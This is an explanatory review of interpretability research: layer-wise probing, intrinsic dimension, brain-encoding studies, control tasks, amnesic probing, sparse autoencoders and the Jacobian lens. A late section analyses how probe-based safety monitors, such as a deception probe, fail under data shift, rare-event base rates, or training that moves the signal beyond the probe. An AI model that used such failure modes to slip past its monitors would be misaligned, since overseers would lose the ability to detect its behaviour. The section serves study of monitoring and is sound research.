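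They suggest that the final layer is too specialised for the model's training objective, which is usually to predict the next word. Their tests of image transformers support this. In four models that do not predict images patch by patch, accuracy rose until the last layers. A fifth model, AIM, learned to predict each patch of an image from the patches before it, and its accuracy peaked in the middle layers.

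*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a much larger comparison, using more than 144,000 linear probes trained on language and image models. The probes covered the residual stream after each layer and the outputs of the components inside each layer. In language models, an exhaustive search for the best place to probe improved on the final residual stream, and always probing one particular component 60% of the way through the model captured 86% of that improvement. In image models, the best location was most often in the final layer, but corrupting the test images, for example with blur or noise, moved it earlier.

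In image models, probes worked best on MLP units in 65% of the combinations of model and dataset, compared with 6% for the residual stream. Some of this advantage may come from the larger size of MLP layers, which gives the probe more numbers to work with.

Properties more relevant to AI safety also tend to be readable by the middle layers. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a classifier using layer 12 of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers told true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) found that probe accuracy in six models peaked between 21% and 52% of the way through the layers, then fell by 7 to 12 percentage points. *How Much is Left?* (2026) tested how well probes could predict the remaining length of a model's answer and found that most of the improvement came in the middle third of the layers and none in the upper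 third.

There are exceptions, even within a single model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-1.7B, the correctness of an answer was easiest to read in the middle of the model, but the difference between a refusal and a wrong answer was easiest to read in the last block.

The best layer to probe can also shift with model size. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) used probes to distinguish prompts that test a model from prompts typical of ordinary use. The probes worked best about 96% of the way through the network in Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights, but in the first few blocks in those with 14 and 32 billion. Probes that early in the network may detect little more than the wording typical of tests.

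### A valley in the middle

The clearest evidence that middle layers are hard to read comes from *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, in which Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) trained probes to identify the input word at each position. The probes were very accurate in the earliest layers, did worst around the middle, partly recovered in later layers, and declined again near the output.

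Rizwan and colleagues also tested whether a model places sentences with the same meaning close together. Each test used a sentence, a paraphrase and a distractor that shared many of the sentence's words but meant something else. For example, "a dog chases a red ball" means roughly the same as "a hound runs after a crimson ball", but shares more words with "a red dog chases a ball". The model passed if the sentence and its paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the distractor. When the researchers averaged the activations over all the words, performance often dipped in the middle layers before recovering.

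Many of the standard text tasks showed a similar dip between 40% and 60% of the way through the model, where Skean and colleagues had often found the best results. Scores usually peaked in the last few layers, though not always in the final one. Both teams found that the final layer is often not the best, but they disagree about the middle layers. They tested mostly different models, which may explain some of the disagreement, but the two results don't show which pattern is more typical.

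Skean and colleagues also found a middle-layer dip in *entropy*, a measure of how widely the activations for the words in one prompt spread over different directions. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) traces the dip to the first token in the prompt, whose activation becomes extremely large in these layers, so the dip doesn't necessarily mean that the middle layers lose information.

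To see how one token can have this effect, suppose ten tokens have activations of equal length, all at right angles to one another. The entropy measure gives ten effective directions. If the first activation becomes 100 times as long and the others stay the same, the measure falls to about 1.01, even though the other nine tokens are as easy to tell apart as before.

These results don't support a general claim that middle layers are the hardest to read. In language models, it is often easy to read truth, topic or grammar from the middle layers but hard to recover the exact words of the input, and the best layer depends on the property and the model. In most image networks, readability improves with depth. The results also cover only properties that someone thought to label, so they don't show how much of a layer's activity remains unexplained.

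### Does dimensionality peak in the middle?

High dimensionality is one of the main reasons for comparing middle layers with association cortex. Researchers who study language models usually measure *intrinsic dimension*, which is roughly how many numbers it takes to specify a point's position among its neighbours. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1, even though it lies in a two-dimensional plane, because one angle is enough to locate any point on it.

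One way to estimate it uses the distances from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In a space with many dimensions, most of the nearby volume lies far from the centre, so the two distances tend to be similar. If the points are locally spread evenly, the median ratio of the larger distance to the smaller is

2^(1/d),

where d is the intrinsic dimension. The ratio is 2 for a line, about 1.07 for ten dimensions and about 1.04 for twenty.

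Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, applied a refined version of this method to five 32-layer language models. They fed the models sequences of 20 word fragments from books, web text and Wikipedia, and used the activation at the last position. In four models, intrinsic dimension rose to a peak that began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT, the peak ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. Shuffling the text made the peak much lower, and untrained models had no peak, so it seems to reflect something the models learned about language.

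As the peak began, probes became less accurate at detecting the length of the input and the presence of particular words. Probes for grammar and meaning reached their maximum accuracy, or close to it, within the peak and mostly stayed accurate afterwards. High dimensionality therefore coincides with easier decoding of abstract properties, much as mixed selectivity can help a linear decoder. Models whose peak came earlier were also better at predicting the next word, but this correlation comes from only a few models.

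Later work broadly confirms the peak in intrinsic dimension, but papers place it at different depths. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) found it in the middle layers of every model tested, and some had a second peak near the end. *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) places it in the middle-to-deep layers. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), which used a different estimator, found a peak only 10% to 20% of the way through the network. It also found that dimension explained only 18% of the variation in how well its classifiers worked.

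These numbers can't be compared directly with those from the brain. Rigotti and colleagues estimated the dimension for prefrontal neurons from what a linear readout could learn, rather than from distances between neighbouring points. In six language models, *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) found a peak intrinsic dimension of about 19 to 22, or 1% to 3% of the available dimensions. A low intrinsic dimension doesn't rule out a flexible readout, because a curved surface with few intrinsic dimensions can still extend in many directions.

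Intrinsic dimension has been estimated in both image networks and brains, which allows a closer comparison. *Prune and distill* (Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues, 2022) measured it in four visual areas of anaesthetised rats that were shown 10 objects from 38 views each. It rose from the primary visual cortex to the third area and fell in the fourth, a pattern similar to the one earlier work had found in image networks. But the fall was measured between only two areas. The result shows that part of the visual system resembles an image network, but because all four areas are visual, it leaves open whether association cortex resembles the middle of one.

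### Predicting brain activity from middle layers

Studies of language provide more direct evidence. A person reads or listens to a story in an fMRI scanner, and a language model processes the same text. The researcher fits a linear encoding model that predicts the brain's responses from one layer's activations, and tests it on new text. Repeating this for every layer shows which layer predicts the responses best.

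In *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues reviewed 25 fMRI studies of this kind. Toneva and Wehbe had reported in 2019 that middle layers best predicted activity in the brain's language areas, and many later studies found the same. But predictions from OPT models were best about three-quarters of the way through the network, those from LLaMA models peaked fairly early, and those from the speech model Whisper improved steadily with depth. López-Cardona and colleagues treat the middle-layer advantage as a general trend rather than a precise law, because the studies used different data and methods.

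Researchers disagree about why language models predict brain activity. One proposal is that both models and brains predict upcoming words. But Merlin and Toneva controlled for next-word prediction and information about individual words, and found that models still predicted activity in language areas. Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words, roughly the amount a child might encounter, already predicted brain activity almost as well as models trained on billions. Further improvements in word prediction did not improve the predictions of brain activity.

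Encoding models may also predict better simply because they have more activations to fit. Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size and found that the apparent advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. This is a serious problem for comparisons between models, but it can't by itself explain why a model's middle layers do better than its final layer, because the residual stream has the same number of dimensions throughout.

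Antonello and Cheng (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, propose that a model first builds up abstract meaning and then turns it into a prediction. López-Cardona and colleagues report that Antonello and Cheng found that layers with a higher intrinsic dimension predicted brain activity better, and that the first phase took up fewer layers as training progressed. The layers with the highest intrinsic dimension do not always predict best. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) used language models' activations for image captions to predict visual responses in the brain, and the best predictions came from layers after the phase of high intrinsic dimension.

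The abstraction account fits the results from probes, so the brain data are not fully independent evidence for it. An encoding model of this kind is much like a probe whose label is the fMRI signal. If middle layers make meaning easy to read, and language areas respond to meaning, then middle layers should predict those areas well, even if the network and the brain compute meaning in completely different ways. fMRI also cannot show whether they share a coding scheme such as nonlinear mixed selectivity, because it averages over so many neurons.

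### The mimic effect

RSA, which compares two systems by the similarities among their responses to different stimuli, can give a high score to systems that rely on different properties. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, call this the *mimic effect*. For example, suppose one system responds only to how shiny an object is and another only to its shape. Balloons and light bulbs are both shiny and round, and dogs are neither. Both systems would respond similarly to the balloon and the bulb and differently to the dog, so RSA would find a close match.

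The researchers produced the effect with real recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques. They added a small patch to each image the monkeys had seen, in a position that revealed the object's category. They placed the patches close together for categories that evoked similar responses in the monkeys. A network trained on these images learned to rely entirely on the patch, and its accuracy fell to about chance when they removed the patch.

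Even so, this network's RSA score with the monkeys matched that of a network trained on the same images without patches. When the researchers put the patches in positions unrelated to the monkeys' responses, the score fell significantly. It was also low when they tested the network on images with no patch. A high score can therefore depend on the choice of stimuli as much as on the systems being compared.

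In this experiment, the researchers deliberately arranged the patches to match the monkeys. They argue that ordinary image sets could have a similar effect, because categories often form a natural hierarchy. Cats and dogs resemble each other in shape, colour and texture more than either resembles a ship, so systems that rely on different properties could still group images similarly. One remedy is to test stimuli in which these properties don't go together, such as shiny dogs and matt balloons.

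Most of the studies in López-Cardona and colleagues' review used encoding models rather than RSA, so this experiment doesn't directly undermine them. But many properties of natural stories also occur together, and an encoding model can rely on any of them.

### Differences that affect the comparison

Even if middle layers and association cortex represent similar information, they process it differently. Association areas send signals back to sensory areas, and activity can circulate for seconds while an animal remembers something or makes a decision. In a single pass through a transformer, signals move only from earlier layers to later ones. A middle layer therefore always computes at the same point in the sequence, whereas an association area can take part both before and after a sensory area responds.

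A cortical area also receives signals only from the areas connected to it. In a transformer, the shared residual stream can carry information through the middle layers even if none of them uses it. A probe at layer 15 might detect information that layer 3 wrote and only layer 28 reads.

The residual stream also makes it hard to compare single units with neurons. An MLP unit has its own nonlinear function, so there is some reason to expect its activation to mean something. Gurnee and colleagues note that there is no such reason for the individual numbers in the residual stream, where features can lie in any direction. We therefore learn little about how the network computes from finding that one of these numbers mixes several variables. A biological neuron is a physical cell with its own inputs and output, so its selectivity is more natural to study.

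The most useful difference for researchers is their complete access to an artificial network. Klindt and colleagues had recordings from 449 sites in the monkeys' visual cortex but no map of how the sites were connected. In a transformer, researchers can read every weight. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found units that respond to punctuation at the end of a sentence, then used the weights to calculate how these units affect the scores for the next word. The units mostly raise the scores of words with a capital letter and lower those of words without one, which makes sense because the next word starts a new sentence. For a unit in a middle layer, this calculation, like the logit lens, leaves out any effect that passes through later layers.

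## Does a network use what a probe finds in it?

Probes often read middle layers accurately, but the rest of the network may not use the information they find. Language researchers began to test for this in 2019. They first checked whether probes were really reading the network, then removed properties from the network to see what changed. Networks depended heavily on some readable properties and not at all on others, and a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to which properties the network used.

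### Random labels as a control

Researchers train a probe on labelled examples, so it may learn the task for itself instead of reading an answer from the network. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this by giving probes a task whose answers the network could not have learned. The ordinary task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. In the *control task*, every word in the vocabulary received one of the 45 labels at random and kept it in every sentence. A probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label.

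Hewitt and Liang subtract accuracy on the control task from accuracy on the real one and call the difference the probe's selectivity (which has nothing to do with the selectivity of a neuron). They tested probes on ELMo, an early language model built from recurrent layers:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
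| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one, but it learned meaningless labels almost as well as real ones. We can therefore infer little about ELMo from its high score.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe for parts of speech was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe to memorise. Other comparisons of probe accuracy across layers can be misleading for the same reason.

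*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task reflects only the probe. Its probe reached 74% on random labels, which would make it unselective, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The random labels depend on the word, so a network that makes words easy to tell apart helps the probe predict the labels. *Pareto Probing* (2020) recommends judging a probe by its accuracy and complexity together, because researchers can game either one alone.

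Control tasks have since become a standard baseline, and researchers adapt them to the shortcut that might explain a probe's accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes 50 probes that predict when activation patching will succeed. Patching works more often with activations from early in a model's chain of reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To test for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. They scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Choice probability is the same calculation for a neuron. All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other.

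A probe that passes such a test is reading something from the network. The test does not show whether the network uses it.

### Properties that the task doesn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on tasks for which a property was useless and then probed for that property. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Some networks learned from ordinary examples. Others learned from the same number of examples, but with every sentence in the past tense, so tense could not help the second group choose an answer.

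The probes identified tense equally well whether or not the network's task needed it. In one type of recurrent network, a probe was 82.9% accurate after ordinary training and 82.8% accurate after training on the past tense alone. Guessing would score 50%. Much of the information about tense came from the ready-made word vectors that the networks started with. When the researchers started from random word vectors instead, accuracy fell to about 63% in both cases.

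They then built an artificial task in which a network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter. Half the strings, chosen at random, contained the letter *c* somewhere after the start. The *c* had no bearing on the answer, yet a probe could detect it well above chance. Networks with fewer units retained less of this irrelevant information, which suggests that networks retain it partly because they have spare capacity.

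Ravichander and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use probe accuracy to work out what information a network relies on. They add that a failed probe can be more informative than a successful one. But a failed probe isn't conclusive, because a later layer might use the information in a format the probe can't read.

### Removing a property

A more direct test is to delete the property and see whether the network gets worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions the probe used from BERT's activations, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe could beat always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

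With nothing removed, BERT's accuracy was 94%. (In this version of the test BERT could see the word it had to predict.)

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92% | 62% | 90% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 94% | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 83% | 94% | 94% |
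| Grammatical relation to other words | 76% | 7% | 12% |

BERT needed part-of-speech information, especially to predict small grammatical words. Removing it made the model replace "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". Removing information about phrase boundaries did no harm, although a probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common label. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal (0.085). Six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, but the phrase-boundary result alone shows that a probe can find information the network doesn't use.

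The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because the method removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing random directions was nearly as destructive. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the test with more precise methods. One of these, mean projection, removes a single direction per label:

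w = (average activation for the label) − (average activation for all other labels)
h′ = h − (h·w / w·w) w

The second line subtracts the part of the activation h that lies along w. For 41 grammatical relations, this removes at most 41 directions. Word-prediction accuracy then fell from 94% to 79%, while removing 41 random directions left it at 94%. In a rerun of the original method, accuracy fell to 9%, and to 5% with the random control. BERT does use grammatical relations, but most of the drop in the original experiment came from damage to other information in the activations.

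Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not have the data to retest phrase boundaries. That null result is less vulnerable to the same problem, though, because collateral damage would make a property look more important than it is.

Removal can also do too little, because it deletes only what a linear probe can detect, and later layers may rebuild the property from what remains. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from any one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. This limitation matters less at the last layer, where they treated the rest of the model as a single linear step.

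Removing properties from one layer at a time showed that the layer where a probe reads a property best is not always the layer where that property matters most. When BERT predicted hidden words, as it does in training, deleting the part of speech did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, but probes could read it accurately only in the late layers. Deleting phrase boundaries did the most damage at layers 5 to 7 of 12, so what a probe finds at the last layer may be left over from processing in earlier layers. These results used the older removal method, so the exact layers are uncertain.

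Amnesic probing established the practice of comparing a targeted removal with a random one of the same size. Better removal methods have spread more slowly. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues counted 125 citations of the original removal method since 2024 in papers that mentioned neither of the newer methods.

### Selective units and important units

Researchers who study single units face the same problem, because a unit that responds strongly to one category looks important. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how selective each unit in three image networks was:

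selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r)

Here m is the unit's average activation for its preferred category and r is its average for the others. A unit that averages 9 for dogs and 1 for everything else scores 0.8. The researchers then ablated units one at a time and measured how much worse the network performed.

A unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of its importance. In a network that recognised handwritten digits, the correlation between the two was 0.095. In one that sorted small photographs into ten categories, it was −0.43, so more selective units tended to matter less. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed none.

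Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy is the wrong measure. They ablated a unit that responded to beds in a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 points on bedrooms. In general, the more selective a unit was, the more its removal reduced accuracy on the worst-affected category. That drop will always be fairly big, partly by chance, because it is the largest of 365 changes, but the affected categories also made sense. Removing a waterfall unit mostly reduced accuracy on waterfalls, fountains and hot springs.

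Both studies ablated units in finished networks, which had learned to work with those units in place, and duplicate units may have hidden some of the effects. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed the training instead. They added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

classification error − α × (average selectivity)

A negative α penalises selective units and a positive one rewards them. In one network, the penalty could cut average selectivity to about two-fifths of its usual level without reducing accuracy, and almost to zero with an accuracy loss of about 2%. In another, reducing selectivity improved accuracy by more than 2%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network.

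These findings are compatible. A network with a bed unit may rely on it to recognise bedrooms, even though training could have produced an equally good network without one. To explain a particular network, a researcher needs Zhou and colleagues' test of specific behaviour. Leavitt and Morcos's result is evidence against the assumption that networks must rely on selective units.

### Equal importance, unequal variance

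A used property can also be hard to notice. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two features of a list of 32 bits. The easy feature was the value of a single bit. The hard one was whether the sum of four other bits was odd:

easy = A
hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

The networks learned both the easy and the hard feature perfectly and got them right on new inputs. Each feature had its own output, so both were equally important to the task. Lampinen and colleagues then measured how much of the variance each feature explained in the penultimate layer, one linear step before the output. The easy feature explained over 50% and the hard one around 5%. The imbalance is similar to that in the three-bit network, except that these networks use both features.

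Such a small share is enough because the last layer can give a weak signal large weights. For a yes-or-no feature that is true half the time, the explained variance is a quarter of the squared distance between the average "yes" and "no" activations, so a tenfold difference in variance is only about a threefold difference in distance (√10 ≈ 3.2). Lampinen and colleagues confirmed that both features were causal by moving activations along each feature's direction. This flipped the network's answer for that feature without affecting the other, and the hard feature needed a smaller push.

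They found two reasons for the imbalance. Networks learn the easy feature first, and features learned earlier take up more variance. The easy feature's share kept growing after the network had mastered it, while the network was learning the hard one. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The other reason is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways, as with the two pairs of units that can each produce an XOR. If a network uses a mixture of these, the activity that computes the hard feature is spread over many directions, and little of it lines up with the final answer. To capture all of it, the researchers measured the variance explained by every possible pattern of the relevant bits. A large gap remained when they changed only the measure. When they also trained the hard feature first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the hard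 feature explained slightly more variance than the easy one.

The imbalance affects several common methods:

- **PCA:** A plot of the first two principal components shows two clear clusters for the easy feature and no sign of the hard one. If a researcher keeps only those two components, the network still reports the easy feature perfectly but can only guess at the hard one. It needs at least four components to do better.
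- **RSA:** A network trained on both features looks very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. Networks trained only on the hard feature do not even look much like each other.
- **Regression:** An encoding model can explain most of the variance while missing a feature that controls half of the network's outputs.

The same effect could distort comparisons with the brain. Researchers often use one person's brain activity to predict another's, and treat the resulting score as the upper limit for a model. If two brains compute something difficult in different formats, the limit doesn't account for that computation, and a model can reach it without doing the computation. Lampinen and colleagues offer this as a possibility, since nobody has shown that brains have the same imbalance.

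A linear probe trained on the right labels could still find the hard feature, but the researcher has to think of the feature first. Interventions don't remove this difficulty, because researchers usually use PCA, clustering or regression to choose what to intervene on. They may confirm that the easy feature matters and never test the hard one.

The size and direction of the imbalance vary. Rare features take up less variance than common ones, and in transformers, features that the model outputs early take up more than those it outputs late. Some image networks favoured colour, the easiest property to learn, while others favoured shape, the hardest. Training with the popular Adam method and moderate dropout, which switches units off at random, slightly favoured the hard feature.

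The layer matters too. In transformers that classified strings of nested brackets, the simplest feature dominated just before the output. At the end of the encoder, the part that processes the input, the dominant feature was how deeply the brackets were nested. The figures of 50% and 5% therefore can't simply be carried over to middle layers, though low variance is a poor reason to ignore a signal there as well. (The representations that Gurnee and colleagues linked to silent reasoning in 2026 also account for only a small share of the variance.)

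### The same problems in sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders find features without labels, so they can find ones that researchers haven't thought of. But they are trained to reconstruct activations, and a feature with little variance contributes little to the reconstruction. Lampinen and colleagues point out that an autoencoder may therefore miss features that matter to the computation.

The training formula for the common version shows how this can happen. Suppose a feature has strength a and its direction has length 1 and doesn't overlap with any other. The best value f for the autoencoder to assign to it minimises

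(a − f)² + λf,

which gives f = a − λ/2, or zero if a is less than λ/2. Take the easy and hard features from the experiment, with strengths of 1 and 0.32. If λ is 0.8, the autoencoder records the easy feature at 0.6 and drops the hard one completely. Newer autoencoders use different penalties, but a squared error still gives priority to strong features.

Even when an autoencoder finds a feature, the inputs that activate it may be a poor guide to its effects. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two separately in Google's Gemma 2 models. For each feature, they used the logit lens to find the 20 tokens that its direction most directly promotes. The *input score* is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that appear on this list. For the *output score*, they strengthened the feature while the model read "In my experience," and measured how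 much more likely the highest-ranked token from the list became.

Features rarely had both a high input score and a high output score. One feature in layer 8 responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Strengthening it moderately had no useful effect, and strengthening it a lot made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Strengthening it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

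Features in the first half of the models mostly had high input scores, and those in the last third had high output scores. Features in between scored low on both. Arad and colleagues suggest that these features play intermediate roles. Their low output scores may also partly reflect the limits of the logit lens, since a middle-layer feature could act through later layers to promote tokens that are not on its list.

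Choosing features by output score made it easier to steer the model's text towards a concept. On a standard benchmark, the published score for sparse autoencoders in layer 20 of the larger model was 0.19. Arad and colleagues scored 0.29 without filtering features and 0.55 after discarding those with low output scores, so the filter accounts for most of the gain. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 1.08.

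Later work supports the distinction. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested the usual practice of steering with the features whose activity correlates best with a behaviour, and found that these were not the best set. Features whose directions resembled an ordinary probe's tended to steer about as well, so selecting by correlation alone had missed useful features.

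### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

If sparse autoencoders recover the concepts a model uses, a probe built on their features should be more reliable than one trained on raw activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. For each task, they chose up to 128 autoencoder features that differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples and trained a linear probe on them. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods, including a plain linear probe.

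The researchers tested whether adding the autoencoder probe to the ordinary methods would improve results. For each task, they chose the method that did best on a validation set and measured its AUC on separate test data, so that a method couldn't look good just because they had tried many versions and reported the luckiest. With plenty of data, the autoencoder probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding it slightly lowered the average test AUC. Adding it also brought no average benefit when there were few examples or very unequal numbers of "yes" and "no" examples. When some of the training labels were wrong, the autoencoder probe did no better than a plain linear probe.

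The most important test for practical use measured how well the probes worked on altered data. On eight tasks, the researchers changed the test examples, for instance by switching the language or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. The plain probes generally performed better.

The autoencoder's readable features did help explain some failures. One probe had to detect the phrase "living room" in English and then in other languages. Its eight features included one for mentions of living rooms and another for objects and materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUC on the altered data by 0.024. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods could often expose spurious correlations and bad labels just as well. Every task came with labels for a known property, so their results don't show that sparse autoencoders are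 useless for discovering unexpected features.

### When prediction is enough

A monitor can warn of a behaviour without identifying its cause. For example, a nurse could use headaches in patients on L-DOPA as a sign that the drug was working. Ravichander and colleagues criticized only the use of probes to explain how a network does its task. They accept that probes can show what information is available to another system that uses the network's activations, and a monitor is such a system. A monitor for phrase boundaries could work well on BERT's last layer even though BERT doesn't use that information there.

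This defence is sound when new inputs come from the same source as the test data, the labels are right, and nobody changes the network between testing and use. Accuracy on examples held back from training then directly estimates accuracy in use, and knowing the mechanism would not improve the estimate. Developers can also put the probe at whichever layer gives the best predictions, regardless of where the network uses the information.

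A probe can fail when two properties that occurred together in its training data no longer do. Lampinen and colleagues trained classifiers on their networks' activations to predict a new label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one. Accuracy on similar data would not reveal this. If conditions changed so that only the hard feature still predicted the label, a monitor built this way could fail even though the layer still contained the information it needed. For example, a deception probe trained on lies that researchers told a model to produce might have learned to detect the instruction to lie rather than the deception.

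A change in how often the behaviour occurs can also make a monitor's alarms less reliable, even if the probe detects the behaviour as well as before. Suppose a probe catches 95% of bad cases and raises a false alarm on 1% of good ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, 99% of its alarms are correct. If only one case in 1,000 is bad, then 100,000 cases produce 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so about 9% are correct. A monitor that tracked the true cause with the same error rates would have the same problem.

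Developers can check for some of these failures by testing on deliberately altered data, as Kantamneni and colleagues did, but only for changes they anticipate. Further training is harder to guard against, particularly if it penalises whatever sets off the monitor. BERT could lose the phrase boundaries in its last layer without getting worse at predicting words, so its task wouldn't preserve the signal. A signal that the behaviour depends on is harder to lose, because erasing it would change the behaviour, but training could still move it into a format that the old probe can't detect.

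## What do interventions on middle layers show, and when do they mislead?

When a probe finds a property in a middle layer, researchers can change that property and see whether the output changes to match. In July 2026, Anthropic published the most extensive experiments of this kind so far. Anthropic found that a small share of the activity in a model's middle layers has most of the influence on what the model reports and on its silent reasoning. Interventions can also mislead, sometimes for the same reasons probes do.

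### What patching leaves open

Researchers can put a number on the effect of activation patching. In the earlier example about the capitals of Italy and France, they would measure how much higher the model scores "Rome" than "Paris". Suppose the difference is +6 in the Italy run and −4 in the France run, and that copying one activation from the Italy run into the France run raises it from −4 to +3. The patch has then restored

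(3 − (−4)) / (6 − (−4)) = 70%

of the difference between the runs. Repeating this for every layer and position shows where the information that distinguishes the prompts affects the answer.

The patch shows where the relevant information is but not what it represents, because it replaces everything that differs between the two activations, including the country, its language and its cuisine. To test one concept, a researcher has to know which direction represents it and change only that direction. A probe can suggest a direction, but the one that best predicts a concept may not be the one that later layers use.

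### Building the Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* finds directions by their effects instead. For each layer and each token in the vocabulary, Gurnee and colleagues looked for the direction that makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later.

A small change to one number in a middle activation causes small changes in the final residual stream, at the same position and at later ones. The *Jacobian* is the table whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which final number i changes with middle number j.

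These rates depend on the prompt, so the researchers average them over 1,000 passages of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_middle(t), for all t′ ≥ t

Here t is the position of the middle activation and t′ is the position where the effect appears. (In practice, the researchers usually stopped at the second-to-last layer, which gave slightly cleaner results.) The matrix J then replaces all the layers that follow, and the model's usual output step does the rest:

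lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

W is the unembedding matrix, and norm is the model's usual rescaling of the final activation. The result is a ranked list of tokens. Each row of WJ corresponds to one token and is a direction in the middle layer, called that token's J-lens vector.

Averaging across prompts separates a concept from how it is used in one prompt. Suppose a small push along some direction raises the score of "spider" by 1.1 and of "eight" by 2 in a question about legs. In another prompt, the same push raises "spider" by 0.9 and lowers "eight" by 2. The average effect is 1 for "spider" and 0 for "eight", so the lens links the direction only to "spider".

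Averaging the derivative can also hide an effect whose sign changes with the context, just as a tuning curve does. For two bits, b XOR c equals b + c − 2bc, and its derivative with respect to b is 1 − 2c, which is +1 when c is 0 and −1 when c is 1. If c is a fair coin toss, the average is zero, even though b affects the output every time. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows that the lens favours directions whose effects are both large and consistent across contexts.

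### Why the best predictor is the worst guide

The logit lens is the special case in which J changes nothing, so it assumes that a middle layer uses the same directions as the last one. The logit lens works fairly well in late layers and poorly in early ones. The *tuned lens* also uses one matrix per layer, but it is a correlational method because researchers fit each matrix to match the model's final prediction as closely as possible.

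For a question whose answer is the colour of Mars, the Jacobian lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The logit lens also shows "Mars" and "red", but before about 58% of the model's depth it returns fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens shows "red" from 38% of the depth onwards but does not show "Mars".

In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of responses that Anthropic invited, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, explains how a lens fitted to the output differs from one based on derivatives. The fitted lens, called the tuned lens, captures whatever usually follows from the current activation. If later layers tend to turn "Mars" into "red", the tuned lens learns to do the same. A derivative measures the effect of a change too small to set off that later processing.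 It therefore mostly reflects what the activation already contains.

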